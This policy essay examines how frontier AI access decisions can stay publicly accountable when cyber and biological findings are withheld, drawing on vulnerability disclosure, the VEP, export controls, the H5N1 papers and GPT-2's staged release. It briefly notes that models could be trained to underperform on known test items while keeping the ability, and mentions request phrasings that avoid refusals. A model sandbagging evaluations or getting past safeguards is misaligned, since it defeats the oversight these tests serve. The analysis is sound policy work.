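# Public accountability for frontier AI access decisions when cyber and biological findings must be withheld

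## Access decisions, sensitive findings and the reasons to publish or withhold

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A handful of companies build them, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Each new model requires an access decision about whether to release it to everyone, to selected users or to nobody, and on what conditions. The decision concerns the public because some models can now find exploitable flaws in widely used software, and developers worry that a model may help a user with dangerous biology. Hospitals, banks and rival developers could gain or lose from the decision, but some of the evidence behind it would also be useful to an attacker.

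Anthropic restricted the rollout of Claude Mythos Preview in 2026 because it was concerned about the model's ability to find software vulnerabilities on its own, according to TechTarget's *Trump AI order targets frontier model prerelease review*. Giving vetted users abilities that are withheld from the public is called trusted access.

A gate is the point in development or release where a model must pass a stated test or review before an access decision. It can come before pre-training, the first large stage of building a model. In November 2026 Anthropic announced that it had raised the safety and security standards it requires before training a new generation of models. It postponed pre-training from November to January, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. HuffPost Greece's *Anthropic* reported that the company may wait longer if it is not satisfied with its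 progress by then.

A capability threshold is a stated level of dangerous ability that triggers extra safeguards or restrictions when a model reaches it. One common measure is uplift, which is how much the model improves a person's ability to do a harmful task compared with the tools available without it. The United States government now has its own threshold for cyber abilities under Executive Order 14409, which President Donald Trump signed on June 2, 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), has the director of the National Security Agency determine when a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then choose to give the government access for up to 30 days before they release the model to other trusted partners, which are organisations cleared for early use.

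### Four kinds of information

It helps to consider the parts of the evidence behind an access decision separately. Arguments about secrecy tend to treat that evidence as a whole, which a developer either publishes or withholds.

| Kind | What it contains | Who needs it | What publication could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| The rule | Who decides, by what threshold, and how to apply for access | Developers and organisations that want access | Let a developer tune a model to fall just short of the line |
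| The record | What the decision was, its date and its scope | Customers, competitors, legislators | Show thieves which models and which users are worth attacking |
| The reasons | The risk, the safeguards, the alternatives considered | Anyone who loses by the decision; other developers facing the same choice | Reveal the outline of a dangerous finding |
| The technical findings | Working exploits, prompts, laboratory methods, raw test results | Software makers, independent evaluators, agencies that can act on them | Help an attacker directly |

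The rule is the easiest of these to publish. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, proposes a public screen for AI based on computing power or capability, with a classified test behind it. The precedent is export controls. For decades the American government published the bit lengths at which encryption fell under control, and performance figures for computing hardware, so companies could work out their obligations while the government's own assessment methods stayed classified. The analogy is stronger for computing power than for capability. Anyone can count the bits in a key, but a stated level of cyber ability means little without the test that measures it, which a government may want to keep secret. Executive Order 14409 makes public who decides and how long a review may last, but its benchmarking process is classified. As of September 2026, the White House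 had not released the framework for the reviews, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

Coverage of Anthropic's November announcement was muddled about what the company had decided. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, presented the news as a halted release. Mathur described a delay to pre-training. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reported both a pause in the general release of new advanced models and a later start to training the next one. The difference matters to a customer planning next spring's purchases. A record with a dated entry for each decision should have been easy to keep and would not have compromised security.

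The reasons for an access decision are harder to publish than the decision itself, because an honest reason reveals some of the finding. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, has proposed three tiers for reporting biological tests, ranging from public to private disclosure. Its *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* generally favours publishing high-level findings, such as an overall risk rating, unless the finding would confirm a specific new biological threat. According to the same brief, some experts want more openness from developers who claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability. Where a model has crossed a threshold, researchers may keep most of the potentially harmful information private and publish little beyond the risk level. This is sensible for security but awkward for accountability, because the public is told less about the models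 that need restriction than about those that don't.

Even technical findings can be summarized safely. Mathur reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Publishing that total does not help attackers break in, but outsiders cannot check it without more information.

### How true information does harm

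*Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) introduced the term "information hazard" for a risk from the spread, or potential spread, of true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen is an obvious example. A general idea can also be hazardous if a well-prepared reader can work out the details, and sometimes just showing that something is possible will lead others to work on it.

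An attention hazard arises when publication draws attackers to an idea or target, even if the idea is already public. Bostrom argues that an adversary has to find the promising options among countless ways to do harm, and that experts who discuss their worst weaknesses in public help him find them. *Information Hazards in Biotechnology* (Lewis, Millett and colleagues, 2018) gives two historical cases. When Western powers publicly renounced biological weapons in the Geneva protocols, Japan inferred that they thought such weapons useful and started its own programme. American worry about bioterrorism later prompted Al-Qaeda to start one too. One paragraph of *Inoculating science against potential pandemics and information hazards* (2018) omits citations on the ground that each link to a public hazard makes dangerous details a little easier to reach.

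Secrecy can draw attention too. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it. Lewis and colleagues similarly point out that a late, public quarrel over whether to suppress a result draws attention to it. This suggests that developers and governments should settle in advance what a report will leave out. An adversary learns a good deal from a one-off omission that follows a public dispute, but very little if every report of that kind has the same gap.

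The argument from attention hazards has no natural limit, because announcing that a company has restricted a model over biological risk draws some attention to that risk, and so does publishing the threshold. The evidence consists mostly of historical anecdotes like those above, which do not show how much one more announcement adds when newspapers already discuss the subject every week. The argument is a reason to be careful about specifics, but it looks like a weak reason to hide the existence of a decision.

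### Why a software flaw expires and a pathogen method may not

*The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) sets out several conditions that determine whether publication helps attackers or defenders more. Attackers might get the knowledge anyway, in which case withholding it protects little, or they might lack the skill to use it. Publication helps defenders only if a defence exists and reaches the people who need it. The attackers who gain most from publication are therefore those who can apply a finding but could not have discovered it. A capable AI model could plausibly enlarge this group by helping people apply findings they could not have applied alone.

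Software flaws largely meet these conditions. Programmers can often write a patch within weeks, the patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. New flaws are also fairly easy to find, so an attacker may already know about the one in question. These are the reasons for coordinated vulnerability disclosure, in which the finder tells the software maker first and publishes after a fix or a deadline. *Five Things Not to Do When Discovering a Biosecurity Vulnerability* (Millett, 2024) notes that the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency may publish as early as 45 days after it first tries to contact the maker, whether or not a patch exists.

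Some security flaws are hard to fix. In 2003 a researcher published a way to derive a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete remedy was to replace the lock system in each building. Software in equipment that nobody updates poses much the same problem. People who test AI models also learn which tools, prompts or extra training brought out the model's cyber abilities, and those methods may still work against other programs after the first one is patched. For biological testing, the Frontier Model Forum would share the details of such methods only within trusted networks, though it concedes that many experts would publish them.

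Some biological threats have no equivalent of a software patch. Some viruses, for example, are very hard to vaccinate against, and where no defence can follow, publication helps the attacker and does little for anyone else. Millett quotes Hoyt's remark that digital vulnerabilities "have a shorter half-life than biological threats". A biological finding can even grow more dangerous with age. Lewis and colleagues give the example of published genomes, which become easier to misuse as the cost of making an organism from its sequence falls. A release date that looks safe this year may therefore look reckless in ten years, and nobody can take the information back. These concerns apply to the findings a developer is most likely to come across when testing a model for help with weapons, rather than to biology as a whole, where most knowledge has good and bad uses and a treatment can sometimes follow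 quickly.

A weakness in a model's safeguards, such as a way of phrasing a request that avoids a refusal, falls between the two. The Frontier Model Forum would share the specifics only with those who can act on them until the developer has patched the weakness or a fixed time has passed. Its example is 12 months, about eight times the 45 days above. A company that runs the model on its own computers can change the safeguards for every user at once. But the change does not reach downloaded copies, a fix for one phrasing may not block another, and information the model has already given a user about a pathogen cannot be taken back.

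Millett describes a close parallel in the software that DNA manufacturers use to screen orders for dangerous sequences. An ordinary bug in such software can be published after the usual period for fixing it. A gap that lets someone obtain a dangerous sequence may have no fix within that period, or ever, so publishing it on schedule could do harm. In both cases, what the weakness gives access to matters more than whether it sits in software.

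### What disclosure is for

If a developer may withhold some findings for years, the public still needs, among other things, to be able to predict decisions in the meantime. A hospital deciding whether to apply for early access, or a small developer trying to work out whether its next model will face review, needs little more than the rule. Vaibhav Garg and three colleagues at the American cable company Comcast, in an essay published by Aspen Digital, list what a public rule for access to cyber-capable models should settle: who is eligible, what participants must do in return, how access widens over time, who coordinates it, and who sets and enforces the terms. Comcast runs communications networks and could well want such access itself, so the essay partly serves the company's own interest, though this does not weaken the list.

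People also need reasons so that they can contest a decision. The same essay argues that no single company knows all the technology in use across power grids, telephone networks and banks. An excluded operator may therefore be able to point out a real gap in a developer's plan, but only if it knows what the plan assumed. Formal routes for contesting a decision may be narrow. Executive Order 14409, like most such orders, does not itself create any right that people could enforce against the government in court.

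Outsiders can detect favouritism only by comparing many decisions, because a single refusal looks the same whether the applicant was a poor risk or lacked connections. The Comcast paper objects that excluded organisations have to guess whether the reason was risk, relevance or relationships. A published rule and a record of who got access and who did not would let outsiders look for a pattern. Some already suspect favouritism. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that large companies had read the government's review rules while the preview largely left out open-source developers.

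Finally, disclosure lets others find mistakes, and secrecy can hinder this, as a 2013 case showed. Researchers identified what they believed was a new type of botulinum toxin that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They asked to publish without the genetic sequence, and the journal agreed because no antitoxin existed. That limited how many groups could work on an antitoxin. When other laboratories received strains of the organism, their tests contradicted the original claim and showed that an antitoxin already in use worked. Lewis and colleagues conclude that too much caution can itself make a risk harder to judge. They would still set a higher bar for disclosing a finding that might help someone make vaccine-resistant smallpox than for the toxin, where the worst outcome was a new weapon of terror.

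### Motives for secrecy

A company may withhold a finding for safety, but it may also want to protect a trade secret, keep evidence that it knew of a danger out of a lawsuit, or avoid embarrassment over a poor result. Bostrom lists harm to intellectual property and embarrassment as information hazards, alongside pathogen sequences. These are risks to the company, but the public has no comparable interest in preventing them. Although a trade secret may deserve legal protection, keeping it does not make an access decision safer, and embarrassment deserves no protection.

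Official texts often give several reasons for withholding information together. In one sentence, the Frontier Model Forum recommends keeping specific training data private because of misuse, proprietary concerns and attention hazards. A single clause of Executive Order 14409 covers confidentiality, cybersecurity, insider risk and intellectual property for models under government review. Each reason may be justified, but a reader who finds a gap in a report cannot tell which one explains it without seeing the withheld material. People who withhold material also sometimes have more than one motive. Lewis and colleagues quote Keim, a commentator who warned after the botulinum episode that it is "unethical to impede research competitors for personal, professional, or commercial motives".

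Anthropic's November delay shows why it is hard to judge a company's sincerity about safety by the revenue it gives up. Amodei called such delays costly and said that no incident, or credible concern about one, prompted the decision. The company had been on the stock market for less than two weeks, and its shares rose on the news, by 8% according to the Financial Times figure that HuffPost Greece cites. The one-day rise does not show why Amodei acted, but it does mean that a delay for safety can please investors, so outsiders cannot treat it as a pure sacrifice. People can also make the opposite mistake and take honest caution for a cover-up.

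Outsiders can partly test a company's reasons for withholding a cyber security finding by waiting. Once the maker has patched the flaw and users have installed the patch, the safety reason for secrecy weakens, and a company that still refuses to give details needs another one. A dangerous biological method has no equivalent point at which it becomes safe to publish, so a cautious company and one with something to hide would both stay silent permanently. Outsiders can still ask whether the company will show the material in confidence to someone independent who is competent to judge it. A company protecting safety or a trade secret can usually agree to that, but one trying to avoid embarrassment would find it much harder.

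## Secrecy and disclosure in cryptography, software security and virus research before AI

An early argument for publishing the rules of a security system comes from military cryptography. In 1883 the Dutch-born linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs set out six requirements for a field cipher in *La cryptographie militaire*. The second is that the system must not depend on secrecy and must cause no trouble if it falls into enemy hands. Only the key, a short piece of information that the correspondents can change at will, has to stay secret. An army has to teach its cipher to many people, so the enemy will learn it sooner or later, and a new cipher takes far longer to introduce than a new key.

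A gate can work the same way if testers can separate what everyone may know from a small part they can replace. School examiners do this when they publish the syllabus and keep the question paper secret. For an AI model, testers would publish the threshold, the kind of test, the time limit and the name of whoever decides, and keep the individual test items secret. A gate is weak if it works only when developers don't know those first four details.

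The analogy between keys and test items has limits. A key is random, and a cryptographer can calculate how many guesses an attacker needs. Test items only sample a wider ability, so a developer who knows the syllabus could train a model to do badly on that kind of question while leaving the ability in place. New items are also expensive because specialists in biology or software security have to write and check them. Sensitive test findings are more like the messages a cipher protects than like its key. Kerckhoffs never suggested that an army should publish its messages, so his principle supports a public rule but has no bearing on whether to publish a working exploit.

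Governments have sometimes ignored the principle and asked outsiders to vouch for a secret design instead. In 1993 the United States proposed the Clipper chip, an encryption device for telephones that let government agencies recover the key. The National Security Agency (NSA) kept its cipher, Skipjack, classified, but the government invited five outside cryptographers to examine it. They found no significant weakness. In 1994 Matt Blaze, who later published the master-key attack on building locks, showed that a user could forge the data field that agencies needed to recover the key. The five reviewers seem to have done their job properly, but the government had asked them about the cipher, and Blaze attacked the protocol around it. Anyone who relies on a confidential review of an AI model needs to know what the reviewers were asked as well as what they concluded.

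### How software makers and finders arrived at a deadline

After a worm disabled a good part of the early internet in November 1988, the American defence research agency set up the CERT Coordination Center, or CERT/CC, at Carnegie Mellon University. People who found software flaws could report them to the centre in confidence. The centre passed the reports to the software makers and usually published an advisory once a fix existed. Finders complained that a maker could leave a flaw unfixed for months because nobody outside knew about it.

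Members of the mailing list Bugtraq, which started in 1993, posted full details of software flaws, often with working attack code. They argued that attackers might already know of a flaw, that users could protect themselves only if they knew too, and that public embarrassment made companies work faster. In 2001, after a run of damaging worms, Scott Culp of Microsoft called the practice "information anarchy" and said it had given the worms' writers a blueprint. Arora, Krishnan, Telang and Yang found in a 2010 study that once a flaw was public, its maker became nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Their finding shows that publicity speeds up repair, but it doesn't settle the dispute, because it leaves open how many users attackers reach before the patch arrives.

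The compromise was a deadline. In 2000 CERT/CC announced that it would normally publish 45 days after the first report, with or without a patch. The international standard ISO/IEC 29147, first issued in 2014 and revised in 2018, describes how a maker should receive reports and publish advisories, and a companion standard, ISO/IEC 30111, covers the investigation and repair in between. Together they give coordinated vulnerability disclosure roughly this sequence:

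1. The finder sends a report, with enough detail to reproduce the flaw, to a contact address that the maker has published for the purpose.
2. The maker acknowledges the report, reproduces the flaw and works out which products have it.
3. The two sides agree on a timetable. If several makers share the flaw, or the maker doesn't answer, a coordinator such as CERT/CC can step in.
4. The maker writes and tests a fix while everyone involved keeps the details confidential.
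5. The maker releases the fix with an advisory that lists the affected versions and tells users what to do. Most advisories carry an identifier from the CVE Program, whose more than 400 partners in 40 countries catalogue publicly disclosed flaws.
6. If the deadline passes without a fix, the finder or the coordinator may publish anyway, often with a workaround and without attack code.

The standards leave the length of the deadline to the parties. CERT/CC's 45-day deadline and the 90-day deadline that Google's Project Zero team adopted in 2014 are policies set by the organisations holding the information. This matters for accountability because users don't have to trust the maker's judgement about when to disclose a flaw. The finder doesn't work for the maker, and the date when secrecy ends is fixed before anyone knows how embarrassing the flaw will be.

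### Flaws that a government wants to keep

Government agencies find software flaws too, and an intelligence agency may want to keep one secret for its own hacking. In the United States, a body of officials uses the Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP) to decide whether to tell the software's maker about a flaw or keep it secret. An "equity" is an agency's stake in the outcome. Keeping a flaw secret leaves every user of the product exposed, including Americans.

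Zero Day's *U.S. Government Disclosed 39 Zero-Day Vulnerabilities in 2023, Per First-Ever Report* says that the government wrote a charter for the process in 2010 and classified even the existence of the process until 2014. That year Bloomberg reported that the NSA had known for at least two years about Heartbleed, a serious flaw in encryption software that many websites used. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence denied it. As evidence that it would have disclosed such a flaw, the office revealed the process and described it as "biased toward responsibly disclosing such vulnerabilities". It left out that agencies had failed to follow the process between 2010 and 2013. Michael Daniel, a former cybersecurity adviser to President Obama, told Zero Day that during those years the NSA had reviewed the flaws it found internally, without bringing them to the National Security Council.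 This first public account of the process was misleading about how agencies had behaved, and nobody outside the government could test it.

The government released the 2010 charter in 2016, in response to a lawsuit. Civil liberties groups objected that only government agencies had seats on the board and that nobody represented the public. A revised charter followed in November 2017. The Washington Times (2017) linked its release to the government's loss of classified hacking tools, which attackers had used on a large scale in the United States and abroad.

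The White House's *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017) gives priority to disclosing flaws unless there is "a demonstrable, overriding interest" in using them for intelligence, law enforcement or national security. The charter names the ten departments and offices on the review board. They include the CIA and the Department of Defense, which have offensive interests, and the departments of Commerce, Treasury and Homeland Security, which have more reason to want flaws fixed. The NSA runs the secretariat. The published criteria fall into four groups: defence, intelligence and law enforcement, commercial effects, and relations with other countries. The defence questions include how widely people use the product, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and whether users would install a patch.

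Zero Day also describes the procedure. The agency that finds a flaw submits a description and recommends disclosure or secrecy. The secretariat has one business day to notify the other agencies, which then have five days to say how either choice would affect their work. If the agencies can't agree, the board votes. After a decision to disclose, the finding agency has seven business days to act. The board reviews each year any flaw it has kept secret. If members learn that criminals or a foreign state are exploiting one of these flaws, they have one business day to reconsider.

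The review excludes flaws that an agency buys under a non-disclosure agreement or receives from a foreign government under a memorandum of understanding. A seller who wants to sell the same flaw to several customers will insist on a non-disclosure agreement, so the board may never see some of the flaws that others are most likely to have. Agencies have to tell other members how many flaws they exclude, but the public doesn't get that number.

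Congress made part of the reporting a legal requirement in December 2019. The U.S. Code's *Report on national security systems* and the provisions printed with it require a classified annual report to the congressional intelligence committees, giving the number of flaws that agencies submitted, the number disclosed and the number excluded from review. The unclassified appendix has to include only the number of flaws disclosed and the number of those flaws that makers are known to have patched. An amendment of March 2022 requires the director of national intelligence to publish the appendix.

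Only one appendix had been released when Zero Day wrote about it in early 2025, ODNI's three-paragraph *FY23 VEP Annual Report Unclassified Appendix*. It reports 39 disclosures for fiscal year 2023. Of these, 29 were first-time submissions and ten were flaws that the board had withheld in earlier years and then reconsidered. ODNI lists the number patched as unknown because the intelligence community doesn't collect that figure.

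These figures don't show whether the process favours disclosure. Officials have said that it discloses more than 90% of the flaws it reviews. If that held for the 29 first-time disclosures in 2023, the board kept no more than three new flaws that year, but the appendix would look the same if it had kept thirty. The appendix also doesn't report how many of the disclosed flaws were patched, which is harder to excuse. The cybersecurity agency CISA runs a platform where researchers report flaws in federal agencies' own systems, and its 2023 figures, which The Record published, include 7,058 submissions, 1,094 valid flaws and 872 fixed. CISA can track fixes more easily because the agencies using its platform control the systems. But makers normally announce their patches, so ODNI could find out what happened to 39 flaws without much trouble.

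The ten reconsidered flaws are the most informative part of the appendix because they show that annual review sometimes changes the outcome. The appendix omits the reasons for the reversals and how long the government had used the flaws. Katie Moussouris, a former government adviser, drew attention to what those decisions implied about risk. Zero Day points out that if other attackers had found the same flaws, that fact could help the public judge how dangerous it is to keep one secret. An aide to Senator Ron Wyden, who published the appendix, wanted to know how often agencies with offensive interests outvote those with defensive ones. A yearly total of split votes would answer that and seems unlikely to help anyone attack a particular product.

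### Published thresholds in export control

American encryption rules are among the export controls that De Mooy takes as a model for AI, and their history shows how outsiders can use a published threshold to challenge a policy. In the mid-1990s companies could export products with 40-bit keys fairly freely. In January 1997 a graduate student, Ian Goldberg, broke a 40-bit key in three and a half hours with a network of university computers. By then the government allowed exports of 56-bit products on easier terms, and in 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in less than three days. Neither needed classified information to show that the government was steering foreign customers, and in practice many American ones, towards weak protection, but they could do so only because the permitted key lengths were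 public. Officials relaxed most of the controls in January 2000, though commercial pressure also had a lot to do with that.

Companies can also design products to fall just below a public threshold. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced chips that could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. Nvidia responded with a version of its A100 chip that ran at 400 gigabytes a second, and sold it legally in China until the department rewrote the rule a year later. De Mooy expects similar trouble if computing power is used as a threshold for AI. Developers can arrange their training to stay under the line, algorithms become more efficient, and further training can add abilities with little extra computing. She would therefore let officials update the criteria as the technology changes. The chip episode supports her view. The correction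 took a year, but everyone could see what had gone wrong and the department could fix it. The public might not notice a company that slipped under a secret threshold, though the company would also find it harder to aim for the line.

### The H5N1 papers

Biology is the hardest case because the finding itself is dangerous. H5N1 bird flu rarely infects people, but by February 2013 the World Health Organization (WHO) had confirmed 615 human cases and 364 deaths. Before late 2011, scientists didn't know whether the virus could ever spread easily between mammals. Two groups with US government funding then submitted papers showing that it could.

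The Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks* describes the experiments, both of which used ferrets as a stand-in for people. Yoshihiro Kawaoka's group at the University of Wisconsin put a modified H5 protein into the virus behind the 2009 swine flu pandemic. The hybrid spread through the air between ferrets in separate cages, but it didn't kill them, and existing vaccines worked against it. Ron Fouchier's group in Rotterdam passed a genetically modified H5N1 virus from one sick ferret to the next until it could spread through the air by itself, which took five genetic changes. Kawaoka submitted his paper to *Nature*, in Britain, and Fouchier submitted his to *Science*, in the United States.

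The government asked the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a committee of outside experts, to review both papers. The board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but omit the methods and other details that would let someone repeat the work. The Department of Health and Human Services passed on this non-binding advice in December 2011, a step that CIDRAP's *US government urges journals to omit details of two H5N1 studies* (2011) called unprecedented. The National Academies' *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013) reprints an explanation in which the board's members wrote that they were unanimous and that the potential harm was "of unusually high magnitude". In January 2012 the researchers agreed to suspend such experiments for 60 days.

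Redaction depended on getting the list of mutations to the laboratories and health officials who monitor bird flu and could use it. The government promised secure access for people with a legitimate need but did not set it up in time. American policy since the 1980s has been that fundamental research is open unless the government classifies it, as the Congressional Research Service explains, so there was no existing category for a paper that should reach a Vietnamese virologist but not a terrorist. Someone would also have had to decide who qualified, in many countries and under different laws, and then stop approved readers from forwarding the paper. Bruce Alberts, the editor of *Science*, said in February 2012 that officials had worked hard on a mechanism and had run into all kinds of difficulties. KFF's *Two-Day WHO Meeting On Bird Flu To Release Statement* reported that he was ready to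 publish in full unless they made progress.

That month the WHO brought 22 experts together in Geneva. According to CIDRAP's *WHO H5N1 study group extends moratorium, calls for full publication* (2012), they agreed to extend the pause in research and publish the complete papers later. The group included Fouchier, Kawaoka and representatives of the institute that funded the studies, all of whom had an interest in publication. It also had new data and explanations from the authors that the American board had not seen.

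NSABB met again on March 29 and 30 to consider revised manuscripts. It voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 for communicating the data, methods and conclusions of Fouchier's. NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives the reasons on both sides. The majority thought the mutations didn't appear to produce a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also had new evidence that knowing specific mutations could help surveillance, and they worried that other countries would see the United States as hoarding health information. The minority concluded that Fouchier's modified viruses seemed as harmful as the parent strain, and doubted that surveillance systems could make much use of the mutations any time soon.

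The board's short press statement, NSABB (2012), left out an important condition, which made the vote look simpler than it was. In the full findings, the majority opposed publishing Fouchier's paper as it was then written. They wanted scientific clarifications, and they wanted the paper to exclude any additional information that would let someone build a virus both highly lethal and transmissible through the air.

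Francis Collins, director of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), accepted the recommendations on April 19. In *Statement by NIH Director Francis Collins, M.D., Ph.D. on the NSABB Review*, Collins (2012) noted that the Dutch government was conducting its own review of Fouchier's work. The Netherlands required Fouchier to obtain an export licence before sending his revised manuscript to an American journal. He applied under protest and received the licence. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper in May and *Science* published Fouchier's in June.

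Outsiders could follow this decision unusually well. They knew the board's membership, votes and main arguments, and could see that its experts disagreed about a fact, but none of this information helped anyone make a virus. The public could not see part of the evidence behind the reversal, because the board had met in closed session with unpublished epidemiological data and a classified security briefing. Michael Osterholm, a member, accused the NIH of slanting the agenda. CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* reported the agency's reply that it had circulated a draft on March 21 and could find no comments from him. The public knew about the dispute but had no transcript to help judge it.

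The board thought the review had come too late. It argued that institutions should identify dangerous research before scientists do the experiments, rather than "when a manuscript is ready for publication". It again urged the government to build a channel for controlled access, because it expected more findings that only some people should see.

### Reviewers without names

The government did move the review earlier. In October 2014 it paused funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous in mammals. When the government lifted the pause in December 2017, the health department introduced a framework for "enhanced potential pandemic pathogens" that had a committee examine risky proposals before the NIH funded them. The department published the criteria but not the reviewers' names, assessments or decisions.

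In February 2019 *Science* reported that the committee had approved new work by Kawaoka and Fouchier the year before, and that the government had not announced either approval. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist at Harvard, and Tom Inglesby, who directs a health security centre at Johns Hopkins, wrote in the *Washington Post* that they doubted anyone should do the experiments. They also argued that the public, which would bear the consequences of an accident, was entitled to know who the reviewers were and how they had weighed the risks and benefits. The department replied that the reviews contained proprietary information and details of competing grant applications.

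That reply partly justifies withholding the research plans, since scientists who apply for grants expect the government to protect unpublished ideas from competitors. It doesn't explain the secrecy about the reviewers, because the NIH publishes the membership of its ordinary grant panels while keeping their discussions confidential. It also doesn't explain why the government couldn't announce an approval and summarise its reasons once the competition for money was over. A better argument for anonymity is that naming reviewers of such contentious work could expose them to harassment, but the department could have withheld their names and still published their fields of expertise and any conflicts of interest.

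The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, took much the same view in January 2023. It recommended that the department share non-sensitive information about its reviews, including the composition and expertise of the reviewers and how they apply the criteria. NSABB also asked for more openness that year.

In May 2024 the White House science office issued a broader policy to replace the 2017 framework on May 6, 2025. The day before it took effect, President Trump signed Executive Order 14292, which told the office to revise or replace the new policy within 120 days and stopped some funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. The deadline passed in September 2025 without a replacement, so the order, rather than the 2017 framework, is the starting point for the rules in 2026. It calls for a public source of information on the research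 programmes that institutions report, including those the government suspends, as far as security and intellectual property allow. This would give critics a record of decisions, but the order doesn't require anyone to publish the reviewers' names or reasoning, which Lipsitch and Inglesby also wanted.

### Where the comparison with AI fails

The deadline in coordinated disclosure works because an independent finder can publish when it expires. AI developers usually test their own models, so the company that discovers a dangerous ability also decides what to reveal about it. Outside testers often depend on the developer for access and accept its terms on publication. A deadline in a developer's own policy has some value, but nobody is in a position to enforce it.

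Fixed disclosure deadlines may not suit flaws that AI finds, either. *AI Companies to Play Bigger Role in CVE Program, Says CISA*, in Infosecurity Magazine, reported that Claude Mythos Preview had allegedly discovered thousands of previously unknown flaws in testing. The Comcast essay published by Aspen Digital argues that such models have sped up the discovery of flaws more than their repair. If a small volunteer team receives a hundred valid reports about its program in one week, publishing them after 45 days could expose many flaws that nobody has had time to fix, but a longer deadline would leave users unaware of the flaws for longer. Rapid7, a security company, has called for changes to the VEP as part of a wider response.

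The H5N1 board had an easier task than anyone judging a frontier model. Its members could read two manuscripts in full and question the authors over two days, and they still split 12 to 6 on one manuscript. Nobody can examine everything a model can do. A new prompt or a better software tool may reveal an ability that testers missed, so a decision that was reasonable on release day can become wrong without any change to the model. The VEP's yearly reconsideration therefore suits frontier models better than a single verdict.

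An organisation that withholds a finding can still publish it later, as Wasil, Siegmann and colleagues point out in *Publication Policies and Model-Sharing Decisions*. But that option is worth little if nobody revisits the decision, and waiting leaves other people at risk. *Zero Day* cites a RAND study of one set of secret software flaws, which generally left users unprotected for seven years or more before the maker learned of them or removed them by accident.

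Access to a model is also easier to reverse than publication of a paper. A company that runs a model on its own computers can give a vetted hospital access and later revoke it without ever handing over a copy. American officials couldn't arrange that kind of control for the H5N1 manuscripts. Trusted access provides this control only over the model, because an approved reader can still forward the test report that explains why the company restricted the model.

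## Staged release, published thresholds and reporting tiers, 2019 to 2025

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. GPT-2 could write long passages of believable prose. OpenAI released only a much smaller version and withheld the full model, the training code and the training data. *Better language models and their implications* (2019) cited concern about malicious uses and called the decision an "experiment in responsible disclosure". OpenAI feared that people would use large models to produce spam, fake news and other deceptive, biased or abusive language at scale.

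"Responsible disclosure" is an older name for coordinated vulnerability disclosure, which GPT-2's delayed release resembled only loosely. Nobody could patch GPT-2's ability to write, so a delay could only give other people time to study how someone might misuse it and to build tools that recognise machine-written text.

OpenAI then released the model in stages, smallest version first. Models of this kind generally become more capable as they gain parameters, the values that training adjusts. According to OpenAI's *GPT-2: 6-month follow-up* (2019), the company published versions with 124 million parameters in February, 355 million in May and 774 million in August. It released the full model on November 5, according to Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019). Some outside partners worked with larger versions before the public had them. OpenAI's *Release Strategies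 and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019) explains that the gaps between releases left time to analyse risks and benefits as the models grew.

The decision divided researchers. The online magazine The Gradient published essays on both sides. *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model* called for full release, while *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* argued that AI research could not progress sustainably unless developers considered how people might misuse what they released. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (2019), published on the website of the teaching group fast.ai, made the case for release because that side had received less thoughtful attention, but did not claim to settle the question.

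The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties group, objected instead that OpenAI had hinted at dangers without backing them up, whether or not it was right to withhold the model. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, was milder. His institute had staged the release of its own model, Grover, and he told MIT Technology Review that he applauded OpenAI's intentions but questioned "whether all the fanfare was warranted". Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, replied in effect that the field would one day need examples of how to handle high-stakes research, and that somebody had to create the first ones.

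By August OpenAI had found no malicious use of the versions it had released. It also knew of five other groups that had replicated the complete model, according to *How to Share Dangerous AI*, a summary of its report. That month two recent Brown University graduates published their own copy, trained with about $50,000 worth of free cloud computing. Other developers had released larger models by November, but OpenAI kept to its plan so that the field would have one complete staged release to learn from. It reported no strong evidence of misuse but acknowledged that it could not see every threat.

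This outcome does not show whether the caution was necessary. There would have been the same lack of evidence if the model was harmless, if the delay had prevented misuse, or if misuse had gone undetected. The copies, however, suggest that withholding the last version gained a few months at most. OpenAI described the factors it weighed before each release, such as how soon others might copy the model, but it didn't commit to a result that would have stopped the next one, a gap that later developers tried to fill. Outsiders could not tell whether OpenAI released the 774-million-parameter version because it had passed a test or because it was next in the sequence.

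### Thresholds in company frameworks

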